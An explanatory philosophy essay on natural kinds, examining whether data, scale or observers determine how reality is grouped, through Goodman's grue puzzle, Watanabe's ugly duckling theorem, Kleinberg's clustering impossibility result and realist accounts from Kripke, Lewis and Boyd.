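# Natural kinds, scale and the observer: why the same data can support different divisions of reality

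## What is a natural kind, and what could depend on scale or on an observer?

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than only human convenience, and so supports inference from some of its members to others. Standard philosophical examples are electrons, the chemical elements and, more controversially, biological species. A chemist who finds that one piece of copper conducts electricity expects the same of the next piece, and that expectation is only as reliable as the category "copper". Realists about natural kinds hold that the best scientific categories follow mind-independent divisions, which exist regardless of what anyone thinks, wants or says about them. Conventionalists hold that people create the divisions, and that a botanist's classification of plants is no more grounded in nature than a cook's.

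The word "natural" causes some confusion. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, lists seven possible opposites for it, including "supernatural" and "social", and takes the intended one to be something like "arbitrary". So a natural kind can have man-made members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) counts synthetic elements such as rutherfordium as good candidates. A category like "footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, is not a natural kind because it is based on a buyer's budget and has very little to do with what shoes are like.

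### One jar of gas

A physicist can describe a one-litre jar of nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure as about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with a position and a velocity. An engineer can describe the same nitrogen with only a few numbers, as a fluid with a pressure, a temperature, a density and a viscosity (its resistance to flow). A merchant can describe it as a food-grade commodity with a price, owned by a firm that uses it to flush crisp packets.

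All three descriptions can be true at once, but they group the jar with different things. The physicist groups it with the nitrogen in the air outside, but not with a jar of argon. The engineer groups it with the argon, because both are thin gases whose pressure doubles when their volume halves at a steady temperature. The merchant groups it with plastic film and cardboard, but not with chemically identical nitrogen that lacks a food certificate.

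The fluid and the commodity consist only of molecules, but that doesn't settle which description groups things into real kinds. An engineer who knows the pressure law but no chemistry can predict how the argon will behave, and a list of its molecules would not improve that prediction.

A system's microstate is its complete, detailed state, and a macrostate is a class of microstates that someone treats as one. With a red die and a blue die, "red three, blue four" is a microstate, and "total seven" is a macrostate containing six microstates. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with a less detailed one that treats many states as the same, as when a forecaster gives one average temperature for each ten-kilometre square. Abstraction is the broader notion of a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. An underground railway map, for example, keeps the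 order of the stations but drops the distances. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that someone posits to explain how observations are related. For example, we can't see a bent coin's bias, but we can posit it to explain why a thousand tosses gave seven hundred heads. The engineer's pressure and temperature specify macrostates of the jar. Entropy, on one common definition, measures how many microstates a macrostate contains, which raises the question of who chose the macrostate.

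### Joints, Kinds and induction

Philosophers usually discuss real groupings using a metaphor from butchery. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated 1914), Socrates recommends dividing things by classes "where the natural joints are", and not breaking parts as a bad carver would. He was dividing madness into kinds, as a body divides into left and right sides, so the metaphor was never only about physical things. Later writers have extended it further, and *Plato's joints* (2008) mentions electrons, *Homo sapiens*, care-givers and fear as things people have hoped to find between the joints. A carving, in this sense, is one way of dividing a domain into kinds, objects or variables.

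A cow's anatomy limits the good ways of cutting it up but allows more than one. Khalidi prints the American and British charts of beef cuts side by side, and they divide the same animal differently. A conventionalist will take this difference to show that kinds in general are conventional, but both charts work with the same skeleton and muscles, and a butcher who ignored those altogether would do worse than either tradition.

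Joints are gaps, and *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* raises the question of what they are gaps between. John Stuart Mill's answer, given in 1843, depended on how many properties the members of a class share. Anyone can base a class on any difference, however small, so there is no limit to the number of classes. White things form a class, but someone who learns that a thing is white learns almost nothing else about it. By contrast, generations of chemists had kept finding properties that all sulphur shares and that nobody could have inferred from the ones first used to recognise it. Mill called classes like sulphur real Kinds. He did not count shared properties that the defining one explains, so "Christian" is not a Kind, because Christians' belief accounts for the many other things they have in common.

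Mill's test is probably too strict. The list of an electron's intrinsic properties (mass, charge, spin) is short and may well be complete, in which case the test would then exclude electrons, and hardly anyone wants to deny that they are a kind. On a weaker view that avoids this objection, the properties of a kind come in clusters, so finding some of them gives grounds for expecting the others.

Natural kinds matter to induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, opened by asking what tends to confirm an induction. One puzzle he had in mind was Nelson Goodman's, in which the green emeralds seen so far lend equal support, given an odd enough colour word, to the prediction that later ones will be blue. Quine replied that an induction is sound when its terms stand for kinds, and that things form a kind by being similar. Since any two things are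 alike in some way, this answer depends on which similarities count. Quine thought that people and other animals are born with a sense of similarity, which natural selection has fitted, by trial and error, to regularities in their surroundings. In a passage reproduced on the weblog Evolving Thoughts, he adds that as a science matures, its practitioners leave this animal sense behind and come to count things as similar when they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine".

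The evolutionary half of Quine's account gives a decent reason to trust our inborn sense of similarity on matters such as food and predators, at the sizes and speeds that affected survival, but no reason to trust it on the insides of atoms. For those, Quine has to rely on the scientific half, and so on whatever justifies scientists in thinking that their revised similarities are the right ones.

A category is projectible, meaning that it supports induction, when regularities observed in some of its members can be expected to hold for unobserved members. Khalidi treats projectibility as a relation between two predicates, where P is projectible relative to Q when "x is P" gives legitimate inductive grounds for "x is Q". "Beryllium" is projectible relative to "melts at 1560 K", because a chemist can expect every later sample of beryllium to melt at that temperature. "Has a mass of one kilogram"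 does not support this kind of induction. Khalidi's examples of things with that mass are his laptop and a pineapple, and studying the laptop gives no guidance about the pineapple. Anything with that mass does weigh about 9.8 newtons at sea level, but this follows from a general law that covers every other mass as well, and it does not help predict the object's melting point, colour or taste.

People can be wrong about which categories are projectible. The name "jade" covers two minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium and magnesium) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium), which look alike and which jewellers have long traded as one. A mineralogist who measured the density of one and assumed the other had the same density would be wrong. People do discover such mistakes, which is some evidence that projectibility does not depend only on what they choose to call things.

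### Four meanings of "dependent"

The claim that a kind depends on people or on scale can mean at least four things, and these have very different implications for realism.

Minds may cause a kind to exist. Khalidi's clearest case is the domestic dog, which came about because humans sorted animals into those worth breeding and those not. Dogs are still real, and a vet can discover facts about them that no breeder intended or knew. Animal minds can do this too, as when the preferences of peahens shaped the peacock's tail. Beliefs can also be a direct cause, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a run on a bank that happens because customers believe it will, and the bank really does fail.

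Money, the usual example here, depends on minds more deeply than dogs do. Dogs would survive if everyone stopped thinking about them, but if everyone stopped accepting banknotes as payment, only the paper would be left. Khalidi argues that this is because people's attitudes and practices partly constitute money and do not merely produce it. He still sees no conflict with realism, because minds are part of the world and money enters into causal regularities that nobody controls, such as speculative bubbles that ruin people against their wishes. The attitudes that partly constitute money are those of the buyers and sellers who accept it, not those of the economists who classify it and can get it wrong.

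A kind may be scale-relative, meaning that it exists at some sizes, durations or energies and not at others, without depending on observers or their attitudes. Viscosity is an example. A single nitrogen molecule has none, but the gas in the jar has a viscosity over distances much longer than the average path of a molecule between collisions, which here is under a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The gas would drag on the walls of a pipe even if nobody were there to observe it. Khalidi adds that two fluids with quite different microscopic structures can have the same viscosity, and that engineers or natural selection can exploit this only because it was already true. The disappearance of a kind at smaller scales is therefore a poor argument that it never existed.

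An observer's interests may pick out a kind. The merchant cares about food certificates and the physicist does not, so their categories are to that extent observer-relative, meaning that they depend on an observer's senses, purposes or limits of memory and computation. The philosopher Richard Boyd wrote that kinds which depend on interests and disciplines can be challenged as non-realist. Khalidi thinks this challenge is too hasty, because one of people's interests is finding out what groupings there are. This reply works well for physicists but less well for merchants and cooks, who have other interests, so we need to check separately whether their categories support inferences beyond the purpose that produced them. "Food-grade" supports a few such inferences, for example about contaminants, while "footwear under $100" supports almost none.

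The claim that classifying constitutes the kind does conflict with realism, because it leaves nothing for a classification to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this claim with a quotation from the sociologist Steve Woolgar: "there is no object beyond discourse". On this view, nitrogen is as much a human convention as a rule of chess. The same entry sets out a reply by the philosopher Ian Hacking, who compared two categories with a traceable social history. Paediatricians in Denver launched "child abuse" as a category in 1961, and investigators found real cases of it. An exhaustive British inquiry into "satanic ritual abuse" in the 1990s substantiated none of the charges. If classifying were enough to make a kind, the second category should have had members too. A determined constructivist can answer that the inquiry was only more discourse, but must then explain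 why this discourse confirmed no cases when the other did.

Hacking also described an awkward intermediate case, which he called the looping effect. Doctors classify a child as having attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, adults treat the child differently, the child's behaviour shifts, and in time doctors may have to revise the category. Classifying therefore changes the kind, but it does so causally, and the classifiers don't choose the pace or direction of the change. Khalidi reasonably groups such cases with dogs, which also depend causally on people.

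### What exists and what gets selected

Mill distinguished two questions that are easy to confuse: which differences exist between things, and which of those differences people recognise as grounds for a name. He wrote that the differences exist in nature for trivial classes as well as for real Kinds. A great many groupings may therefore exist, even though any given observer uses only a few.

In the jar, roughly one nitrogen atom in 270 is the heavier isotope nitrogen-15. This matters to a geochemist but not to the crisp manufacturer, and the isotope is there whether or not anyone is interested in it. Khalidi makes the same point with the periodic table, which includes more kinds than its hundred or so elements, because the elements divide into isotopes and group into families such as the noble gases. He cites the philosopher P. D. Magnus, who holds that the world has more joints than anyone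 could ever carve along.

Limits on memory, like interests, affect which patterns an observer picks out. Suppose someone prints a thousand random digits and then prints the same thousand again. A reader who can remember only the last fifty digits sees noise throughout, while one who can remember a thousand predicts the second half without error. The repetition is a real pattern, a regularity in data that permits a shorter or more predictive description than a full listing. It is present for both readers, but only the one with the longer memory can use it.

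This distinction considerably weakens, but does not defeat, the argument that a sorting is invented because people with other purposes would have sorted differently. In some domains, a boundary could go in many slightly different places, with no reason to prefer one over another, and Khalidi concedes that this gives the conventionalist some encouragement. He answers that people then choose by convention which real kinds to label. This works if each of the rival groupings is projectible in its own right. But the more groupings a realist admits, the less it means to call any one of them real, and some philosophers would prefer to count only a small, select set of groupings as kinds.

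### Three positions

The most demanding position is that there is only one objective way to divide the world into kinds. Its defenders, often called monists, typically require that kinds never overlap unless one lies wholly inside the other, as the isotopes of hydrogen lie inside hydrogen. Some also require sharp boundaries, which the chemical elements have. A chlorine atom has seventeen protons, an argon atom has eighteen, and no atom has a number in between. On this view, the merchant's categories are not natural kinds, and the engineer's are only if they fit into the physicist's hierarchy.

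Pluralists hold that there are many objective ways to divide the world into kinds. A biologist can group organisms by ancestry or by diet, and the group that feeds on decaying matter includes worms, fungi and some bacteria. John Dupré, whose version is called promiscuous realism, accepts countless such groupings and insists that we discover them all rather than invent them. Khalidi's view is similar but stricter, because he requires the properties of a kind to be causally connected.

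The remaining position is that observers create the divisions between kinds. Woolgar holds the extreme form. In milder forms, the world also contributes. Khalidi discusses Thomas Reydon's "cocreation" model, in which nature and investigators jointly determine the kinds, and Michela Massimi's proposal that kinds depend on the conditions under which humans can have a comprehensible experience of nature. John Locke does not quite fit this position, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats him as a weak conventionalist. He doubted that people could find natural divisions, but such divisions could still exist.

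Realists of both sorts appeal to success. Hilary Putnam's "no-miracles" argument, applied to kinds, is that categories could hardly serve so well for prediction and technology if they matched nothing in the world. Conventionalists point to the many successful-looking categories that scientists have discarded, such as "phlogisticated air". This was supposedly air saturated with a substance that burning things gave off. No such substance exists, but the gas that eighteenth-century chemists collected under that name was mostly nitrogen, and it reliably put out candles. Their grouping was fairly good even though their explanation of it was wrong. Success therefore seems to be evidence that a category matches something in the world, but not that its users understand what it matches or that a different category would have done worse.

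Agreement between observers is harder to interpret than success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that separate cultures may classify alike because the categories are objective or because human minds find the same groupings salient. To distinguish these explanations, we need to compare observers who differ in their senses, purposes and memory. If there is only one way to divide reality, such observers should come to share it as their evidence grows. If there are many, they may go on using different categories, but each should be able to confirm that the other's categories predict what they are supposed to predict. If observers create the divisions, a category should tend to lose its predictive value when someone with a different mind and different needs uses it.

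## Can data alone settle how things should be grouped?

Evidence can lead observers with different minds to the same categories only if it favours some categories over others. The simplest test case is two observers with the same error-free data. Several results in logic and statistics bear on how much those data alone can settle.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds depends on an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) presents the puzzle through a gemologist whose notebook records that every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a future time t, say the start of 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. No stone has to change colour at t. An emerald that stays buried until 2041 is grue only if it was blue all along.

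The gemologist examined every emerald in her notebook before t and found it green, so every one of them is also grue. She could replace "green" with "grue" throughout, and each entry would still be true. If ten thousand stones support "all emeralds are green", they support "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first generalisation predicts that the first emerald dug up after t will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

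Collecting more emeralds before t doesn't help, because each new green stone fits both generalisations. A green emerald found in 2041 would refute this "grue" generalisation but not one that sets t at 2050. Data can eliminate any particular rival, but infinitely many others always remain.

The logical form of an inference doesn't settle how things should be grouped either. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are. Both inferences go from "this A is B" to "all As are B", so the difference must lie in the predicates.

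Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" does not. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define our "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so a ban on dates in definitions excludes whichever pair of words the speaker did not start with.

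The philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that people apply "green" and "grue" differently. Anyone with normal sight can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but nobody can tell that it is grue without knowing whether t has passed. This is a decent reply because it gives a reason to prefer "green" that does not depend on which word came first. However, the reason concerns the observer's eyes. A creature whose visual system swapped its signals for green and blue at t would recognise something close to grue at a glance, but would need to know the date to pick out green.

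Goodman's own solution was entrenchment: when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one whose predicates are better established in past predictions is preferred. People have made many predictions using "green" and hardly any using "grue". This describes what people do fairly accurately, but it is a weaker guide to what the world is like, since "jade" was well entrenched among jewellers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that entrenchment makes projectibility largely a matter of what language people use and have used. Realists can't accept that consequence, although Goodman did.

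### Why any two things are equally similar

Quine explained kinds by similarity, but he also held that things are similar when they are two of a kind, so neither notion explains the other. Saying that green emeralds resemble one another more than they resemble blue ones therefore does not explain why the green ones form a kind. Someone might try to avoid this circularity by counting the properties that two things share, which would measure similarity independently of kinds.

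Satosi Watanabe proved that this can't work. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story. Suppose the world contains only two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C. If any set of things counts as a class, there are eight classes:

- the empty class
- {A}, {B} and {C}
- {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}
- {A, B, C}

Swans A and B share two classes, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Swan A and duckling C also share two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, as do swan B and duckling C, which share {B, C} and {A, B, C}. By this count, a swan is as similar to a duckling as it is to another swan.

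The same thing happens with any number of objects. To form a class from n distinct objects, we decide whether each object is in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible classes. To form a class that contains two particular objects, we include both and decide freely about the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such classes. This number is the same whichever two objects we choose. With ten objects, there are 1,024 classes, and every pair shares 256 of them.

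In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson restates the proof for predicates, so that it covers every possible description of things, not just sets of actual things. For any two objects, the number of predicates true of both equals the number true of only the first and the number true of only the second. If similarity is the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one of the objects, it is therefore one third for every pair.

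It is surprisingly hard to say which classes should count without relying on the judgement that the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary, even though most people's first response is, reasonably, to exclude {A, C} as silly. Blumson examines several purely logical restrictions. Allowing only properties that something actually has still gives every pair a score of one third. Allowing only the most specific descriptions gives every pair zero, because two different things never share one. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "or" or "not", and Blumson argues that on this view each thing has at most one property, which again gives zero.

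Blumson's preferred solution is still to measure similarity by shared properties, but to weight each property by how natural or important it is. With the three birds, if {A, B} has a weight of ten and every other class has a weight of one, the two swans score eleven together, and each swan scores two with the duckling. If {A, C} has the weight of ten instead, swan A and the duckling score eleven. Every pair shares the same number of properties, so the differences in score come entirely from the weights.

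The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to classify by overall similarity without deciding which features matter. Blumson quotes the philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call that project "hopeless" for biology because, if every characteristic counts, a horse fly is no more like a fruit fly than like a bee. In practice, a biologist who compares insects by fifty measured characters has given those fifty some weight and all others none. The theorem is much less of a problem for realists about kinds, who never thought that all classes had equal standing.

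Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats his own puzzle and Goodman's as examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language, and offers one general theorem to cover both. "Grue" and "green" each pick out one of the many possible classes, so a method that weights all classes equally gives no reason to project one rather than the other.

### Clusters, scales and units

Scientists rarely consider all possible classes. They choose some features, measure them, and look for clusters, which are groups of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. By choosing features, they already supply the kind of weighting that Watanabe's theorem requires.

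Eight points on a line, at 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111, can be grouped by choosing a distance and linking any two points that are no further apart than that. Two points belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them.

| Linking distance | Number of groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | each point alone |
| 2 | 4 | {0, 1}, {10, 11}, {100, 101}, {110, 111} |
| 20 | 2 | {0, 1, 10, 11}, {100, 101, 110, 111} |
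| 90 | 1 | all eight points |

Nothing in the list of points makes one of these distances correct. We could choose the grouping that persists over the widest range of distances, but the result depends largely on how we measure the ranges. Four groups appear at any distance from 1 up to 9, and two groups from 9 up to 89. By subtraction, the range for two groups is much wider, at 80 compared with 8. By ratio, which astronomers often use to compare distances, the ranges are nearly equal, since the first covers a factor of 9 and the second a factor of slightly under 10.

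The data do rule out many groupings. No linking distance yields three groups, and none puts 0 with 110 but not with 10. The groupings also fit inside one another, so an observer who sees four groups and one who sees two are describing the same arrangement at different scales and do not contradict each other.

Units cause a more serious disagreement. Suppose a birdwatcher records four sightings along a river, where x is the number of hours after dawn and y is the distance upstream in kilometres. The sightings are at (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). On a graph, sightings at the same time are 2 apart and sightings at the same place are 3 apart, so grouping nearest neighbours gives a dawn group and a later group. If time is measured in two-hour units instead, the three-hour gap becomes 1.5, and the same method gives a downstream group and an upstream group. Each new group contains one sighting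 from each old group, even though the sightings are the same.

Statisticians often deal with this problem by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Here that puts the four points at the corners of a square, so each is equally far from two neighbours and there is no reason to pair it with either. A better method, when possible, is to find something in the world that connects the two variables. If all four sightings are of one wading bird that wanders at about half a kilometre an hour, three hours count as 1.5 kilometres, and the sightings pair by place. If it wanders at two kilometres an hour, three hours count as six kilometres, and they pair by time. The speed is a fact about the bird, but it is the right conversion rate only for someone asking how that bird moves.

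### Kleinberg's theorem

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered what a clustering method should do whatever the data are. The method takes the distances between all pairs of items and returns a single division of the items into groups. The distances can be any positive numbers, and need not correspond to positions in space. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, restate his three conditions:

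- Scale-invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible division of the items, there are some distances that make the method return it.
- Consistency: if we take the groups that the method has returned, shrink or keep the distances within them, and stretch or keep the distances between them, the method returns the same groups again.

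Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three, and a short argument shows why. Suppose some method did. By richness, there is a set of distances D for which it leaves every item in a group of its own. Take any other set of distances E, and multiply them all by a number large enough to make each one at least as big as its counterpart in D. Since every item was alone under D, changing D to the enlarged E only stretches distances between groups, so by consistency every item stays alone. By scale-invariance, the method must give the same answer for the original E. But E could have been any set of distances, so the method always leaves every item alone, which contradicts richness.

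Single linkage, the method in the table above, shows what the choice involves. It joins the closest groups first, measuring from nearest member to nearest member, and continues until a stopping rule applies. Each of the usual stopping rules gives up one condition:

- Stopping at a fixed number of groups gives up richness. A method that always stops at four groups can never return three.
- Stopping at a fixed distance gives up scale-invariance. With a limit of 2, the eight points form four groups, but if we rewrite their positions from centimetres to millimetres without changing the limit, they form eight.
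- Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance gives up consistency. With a limit of one twentieth, the eight points form four groups, since the limit is 5.55. Now move the last pair from 110 and 111 out to 300 and 301. This only separates the groups further, but the limit rises to just over 15, and 0, 1, 10 and 11 merge.

Few people want to give up scale-invariance or richness entirely, so critics have mostly attacked consistency. Kuroda and colleagues point out that some distances within a group may shrink much more than others. The group can then split into two tight clumps, which consistency still requires the method to keep together. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) describes a weaker condition that allows groups to break into smaller ones but not to change in any other way. Some methods satisfy both this condition and scale-invariance, and can return every division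 except the one in which each item is alone.

Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman argued in 2008 that conditions like Kleinberg's should instead apply to a measure of clustering quality, which takes the data and a proposed grouping and returns a score. Consistency then means that shrinking distances within the proposed groups and stretching those between them must not lower that grouping's score, though another grouping's score may rise more and overtake it. For example, when the last pair of points moves away, the four groups can score better than before while three groups score better still. Ben-David and Ackerman showed that suitable versions of all three conditions are compatible when applied to such a measure.

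I think this is a good answer to anyone who believes Kleinberg showed that the idea of a cluster is incoherent. But it doesn't settle which grouping is correct, because many different measures meet the conditions and they can rank the same groupings differently. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) also objects that the proposal places no requirements on the clustering method.

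Kuroda and colleagues also study methods, but theirs return a hierarchy instead of a single division. Smaller groups lie inside larger ones, as all the groups in the table do. They prove that suitable versions of Kleinberg's conditions are then compatible and that a form of single linkage satisfies them. Several standard alternatives, such as average linkage, do not satisfy them.

But uncountably many methods satisfy the conditions, and they don't all agree. In one example with five items, single linkage finds three groups larger than a single item and smaller than the whole set, while three increasingly strict tests of separation find two, one and none. Each of these results is a subset of the one before. Other methods differ only in the power to which they raise the distances before comparing them, but for some data a group from one method partly overlaps a group from another, so no single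 hierarchy can contain both.

Every method that meets the conditions returns any group whose members are close enough together compared with their distance from everything else. The required separation varies with the method, but for any finite list of methods, some degree of separation is enough for all of them. This is probably the most encouraging result here for a realist, because it means that reasonable methods agree about gaps that are wide enough. But someone must first provide the distances, and the birdwatcher's sightings show how much can depend on them.

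### Can information theory avoid the choice?

One way to escape the dependence on units is to stop using distances and rely only on probabilities. The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers every pair of values, but the values serve only as labels for probabilities. If we recode X in any invertible way, so that different values remain different, and do the same separately for Y, each probability moves to a new label and the total stays the same. For continuous quantities, recoding rescales the probability densities, but the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel. Doubling the unit of x therefore has no effect on mutual information, even though it rearranged the birdwatcher's groups.

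However, mutual information depends on which variables we choose. Suppose it rains in each of two towns on half of all days, and their weather agrees on nine days in ten, whether or not the first town has rain. A meteorologist who records rain in the first town and rain in the second finds about 0.53 bits of mutual information between them. Her colleague records rain in the first town and whether the two towns agree. Anyone can work out either record from the other, so they contain the same facts. But her colleague's two variables have no mutual information, because rain in the first town does not change the chance that the towns agree.

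Goodman constructs "grue" in the same way, flipping colour according to the date of examination just as the colleague flips the second town's weather according to the first town's. Mutual information does not change when we recode colour and date separately, but "grue" mixes the two, so this invariance does not rule it out.

Commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on whether different learners arrive at the same concepts, disagree about whether data alone can settle how things should be grouped. One points out that whether things form a cluster depends on the space in which we plot them. Colours that are close together when plotted by red, green and blue (RGB) may be far apart when plotted by hue, saturation and lightness (HSL). For example, a nearly black red and a nearly black blue are close in RGB, but their hues are a third of the colour wheel apart. Another commenter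 replies that research on natural abstractions, which looks for summaries that are useful to many learners because of how the world is structured, generally uses information theory to avoid favouring any set of axes.

The second commenter is right about colour as a whole. The mutual information between a tomato's colour and its ripeness is the same in RGB and HSL if we treat colour as one variable. It is not generally the same for the separate components, because each component of HSL mixes several components of RGB.

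In a more ambitious example, the same commenter imagines a computer that draws dots from two bell-shaped distributions and then warps the picture smoothly and invertibly until no clusters are visible. The shortest rule for the dots still involves two sources, and the commenter claims that almost any invertible transformation preserves this concept. This is correct if we already know that each dot has a source, because warping doesn't change how much a dot's position reveals about its source.

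Discovering that there are two sources is harder. In one dimension, we can replace each value with its percentile, the share of the distribution that lies below it. This is also an invertible recoding, but it flattens every distribution, so one with two humps looks the same as one with a single hump. If all invertible recodings are equally good, the flattened data gives us no reason to infer two sources rather than one. To recover the two sources, we have to prefer a description with two humps and a gentle warp to one with a single hump and a more complicated warp. That is a preference about which descriptions count as simple, so it is a weighting too.

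The commenter also suggests considering every possible partition of the inputs, along with the inputs' probabilities. This avoids choosing axes, but the full set of partitions, like Watanabe's full set of classes, doesn't favor any grouping, so only the probabilities can. Those probabilities describe the inputs to a particular camera or survey, and they depend on where someone chose to point it.

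### What the proofs leave open

Data therefore need a prior weighting of features, variables or descriptions before they favour any grouping, and the proofs don't show where that weighting comes from. Goodman traced it to linguistic habit, and Quine to natural selection and later to science. David Lewis thought the world provides it, because some properties are perfectly natural and others are natural to lesser degrees.

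The theorems are not evidence against Lewis, because they hold whether the world has sharp natural kinds or none. Watanabe's count uses only the number of objects, and Kleinberg's proof uses only the three conditions, whatever the items are.

Later observations can show that an observer's choice of weights predicts badly. A gemologist who bets on grue will lose her money soon after t if emeralds go on being green. But more than one weighting can pass this test. Sightings from the same hour are likely to share the weather, and sightings from the same stretch of river are likely to share the vegetation, so the birdwatcher could go on making good predictions from either grouping.

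## What do realists say makes a kind natural?

Realists about kinds think the structure of the world determines how much each feature should count in classification, which data alone can't do. They disagree about which part of that structure matters. Some point to what things are made of, some to a short list of fundamental properties, and some to the causes that keep properties together.

### Hidden structure

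In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "water" or "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying structure of the samples people use it for. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. He concluded that this liquid is not water, and would not have been water even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two apart. Kripke added that if gold is the element with atomic number 79, then nothing with another atomic number could have been gold, even though scientists had to discover gold's atomic number.

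Philosophers call such views essentialist. Khalidi lists four conditions that essentialists often place on the properties that define a kind:

- Every member has them, and anything that has them is a member.
- They go with the kind in every possible world where the kind exists.
- They are intrinsic, so a thing has them regardless of its relations to other things.
- They belong to microscopic structure.

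The chemical elements fit these conditions very well. An atom is beryllium if and only if it has four protons. The number of protons determines how many electrons a neutral atom has, which determines almost all of its chemistry. Observers play no part in this; emeralds contained beryllium even when the jewellers who handled them did not know the element existed. Scale matters a great deal, because the condition about microscopic structure excludes any category whose members differ in that structure, as fluids of the same viscosity can. Khalidi objects that this condition and the one about intrinsic properties would disqualify most of the categories that scientists use.

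Khalidi also doubts that anything could count as evidence for the claim about possible worlds. Physicists could ask what would happen if protons had negative charge, or they could ask what would happen if there were another particle, which he calls a "schomoton", exactly like a proton except for its negative charge. The physics is the same either way, so it gives no reason to say that protons must be positively charged.

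Essentialists also need a standard for "same structure". Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each contain an extra neutron, has the same number of protons and electrons as ordinary water, but rats that drink nothing else die. Chemists can call it water or not, depending on whether they count neutrons, and appealing to microscopic structure doesn't settle whether they should.

### A short list of properties

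In 1983, David Lewis accepted that any set of things corresponds to a property, so there are at least as many properties as there are classes in Watanabe's theorem. But he held that only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Things that share one of these really resemble each other, and the full list contains just enough properties to describe everything without redundancy. He looked to physics for examples, such as mass and charge. Other properties are natural to a lesser degree. Roughly, the longer the definition a property needs in terms of the perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is.

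This lets Lewis answer Goodman directly. Speakers can define "green" and "grue" in terms of each other. But if both definitions have to start from properties like mass and charge, the definition of "grue" should be longer, because it has to cover green, blue and a date.

Perfectly natural properties don't depend on observers, and there could be some that nobody ever detects. But Lewis's ranking favours the scale of fundamental physics, since anything larger is natural only to the extent that its definition is short. Length of definition seems a poor guide to projectibility, at least above the scale of particles. "Has negative charge or a mass of one kilogram" has a very short definition and supports almost no inductions. An ecologist can infer a good deal from "predator", even though its definition would be enormously long.

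Khalidi thinks kinds differ from natural properties because kinds involve properties that cluster. He takes clustering as one sign that a property isn't spurious, but concedes that grue-like properties might cluster too, if someone adjusted all the other properties to match. He suspects there may be no satisfactory answer to this, and that it is more productive to ask what holds familiar clusters together.

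### Clusters and mechanisms

Richard Boyd proposed in 1989 that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them in a steady state, or homeostasis. A member needs enough of these properties but may not need any particular one.

Living cells are a good example. Khalidi describes how a cell's parts store DNA, build proteins and generate energy, and how their joint operation keeps the whole cell growing, reproducing and responding to stimuli. A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus, but it has enough of the properties in the cluster to count as a cell. The mechanism also explains why "cell" is projectible, since it tends to produce all the properties together. Boyd's account doesn't favour small things over large ones, and the mechanisms can operate without an observer.

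Not every kind has such a mechanism. As far as anyone knows, nothing inside an electron keeps its charge together with its mass. One kind can also have several mechanisms. In humans, sex depends mainly on the X and Y chromosomes, while in many reptiles it depends on the environment, often temperature. "Female" would then have to be several kinds, although biologists make useful generalisations that cover all of them. Boyd himself came to accept that some natural kinds are not homeostatic clusters.

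The philosopher Carl Craver raised a more basic objection in 2009. He argued that our explanatory aims help determine which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. If so, mechanisms can't provide a neutral standard for judging our categories.

The mechanism of the human heart has no single correct boundary until a physiologist says what it is a mechanism for. If she wants to explain why hearts beat at all, she can leave out the brain. A heart outside the body can keep beating for some time if it has oxygen and nutrients, because a patch of its own tissue sets the rhythm. But to explain why a heart speeds up when someone stands, she has to include pressure sensors in the neck arteries, part of the brainstem and the nerves that connect them to the heart.

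A realist can reply that the physiologist's choice of question doesn't determine the answer. Once she has asked why the heart speeds up, she can block the nerves and see whether the response disappears. Craver himself proposed a test of this sort, in which a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the overall behaviour and vice versa. Chakravartty, in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, distinguishes interests that filter existing kinds from interests that constitute them, and the physiologist's interests seem only to filter existing kinds.

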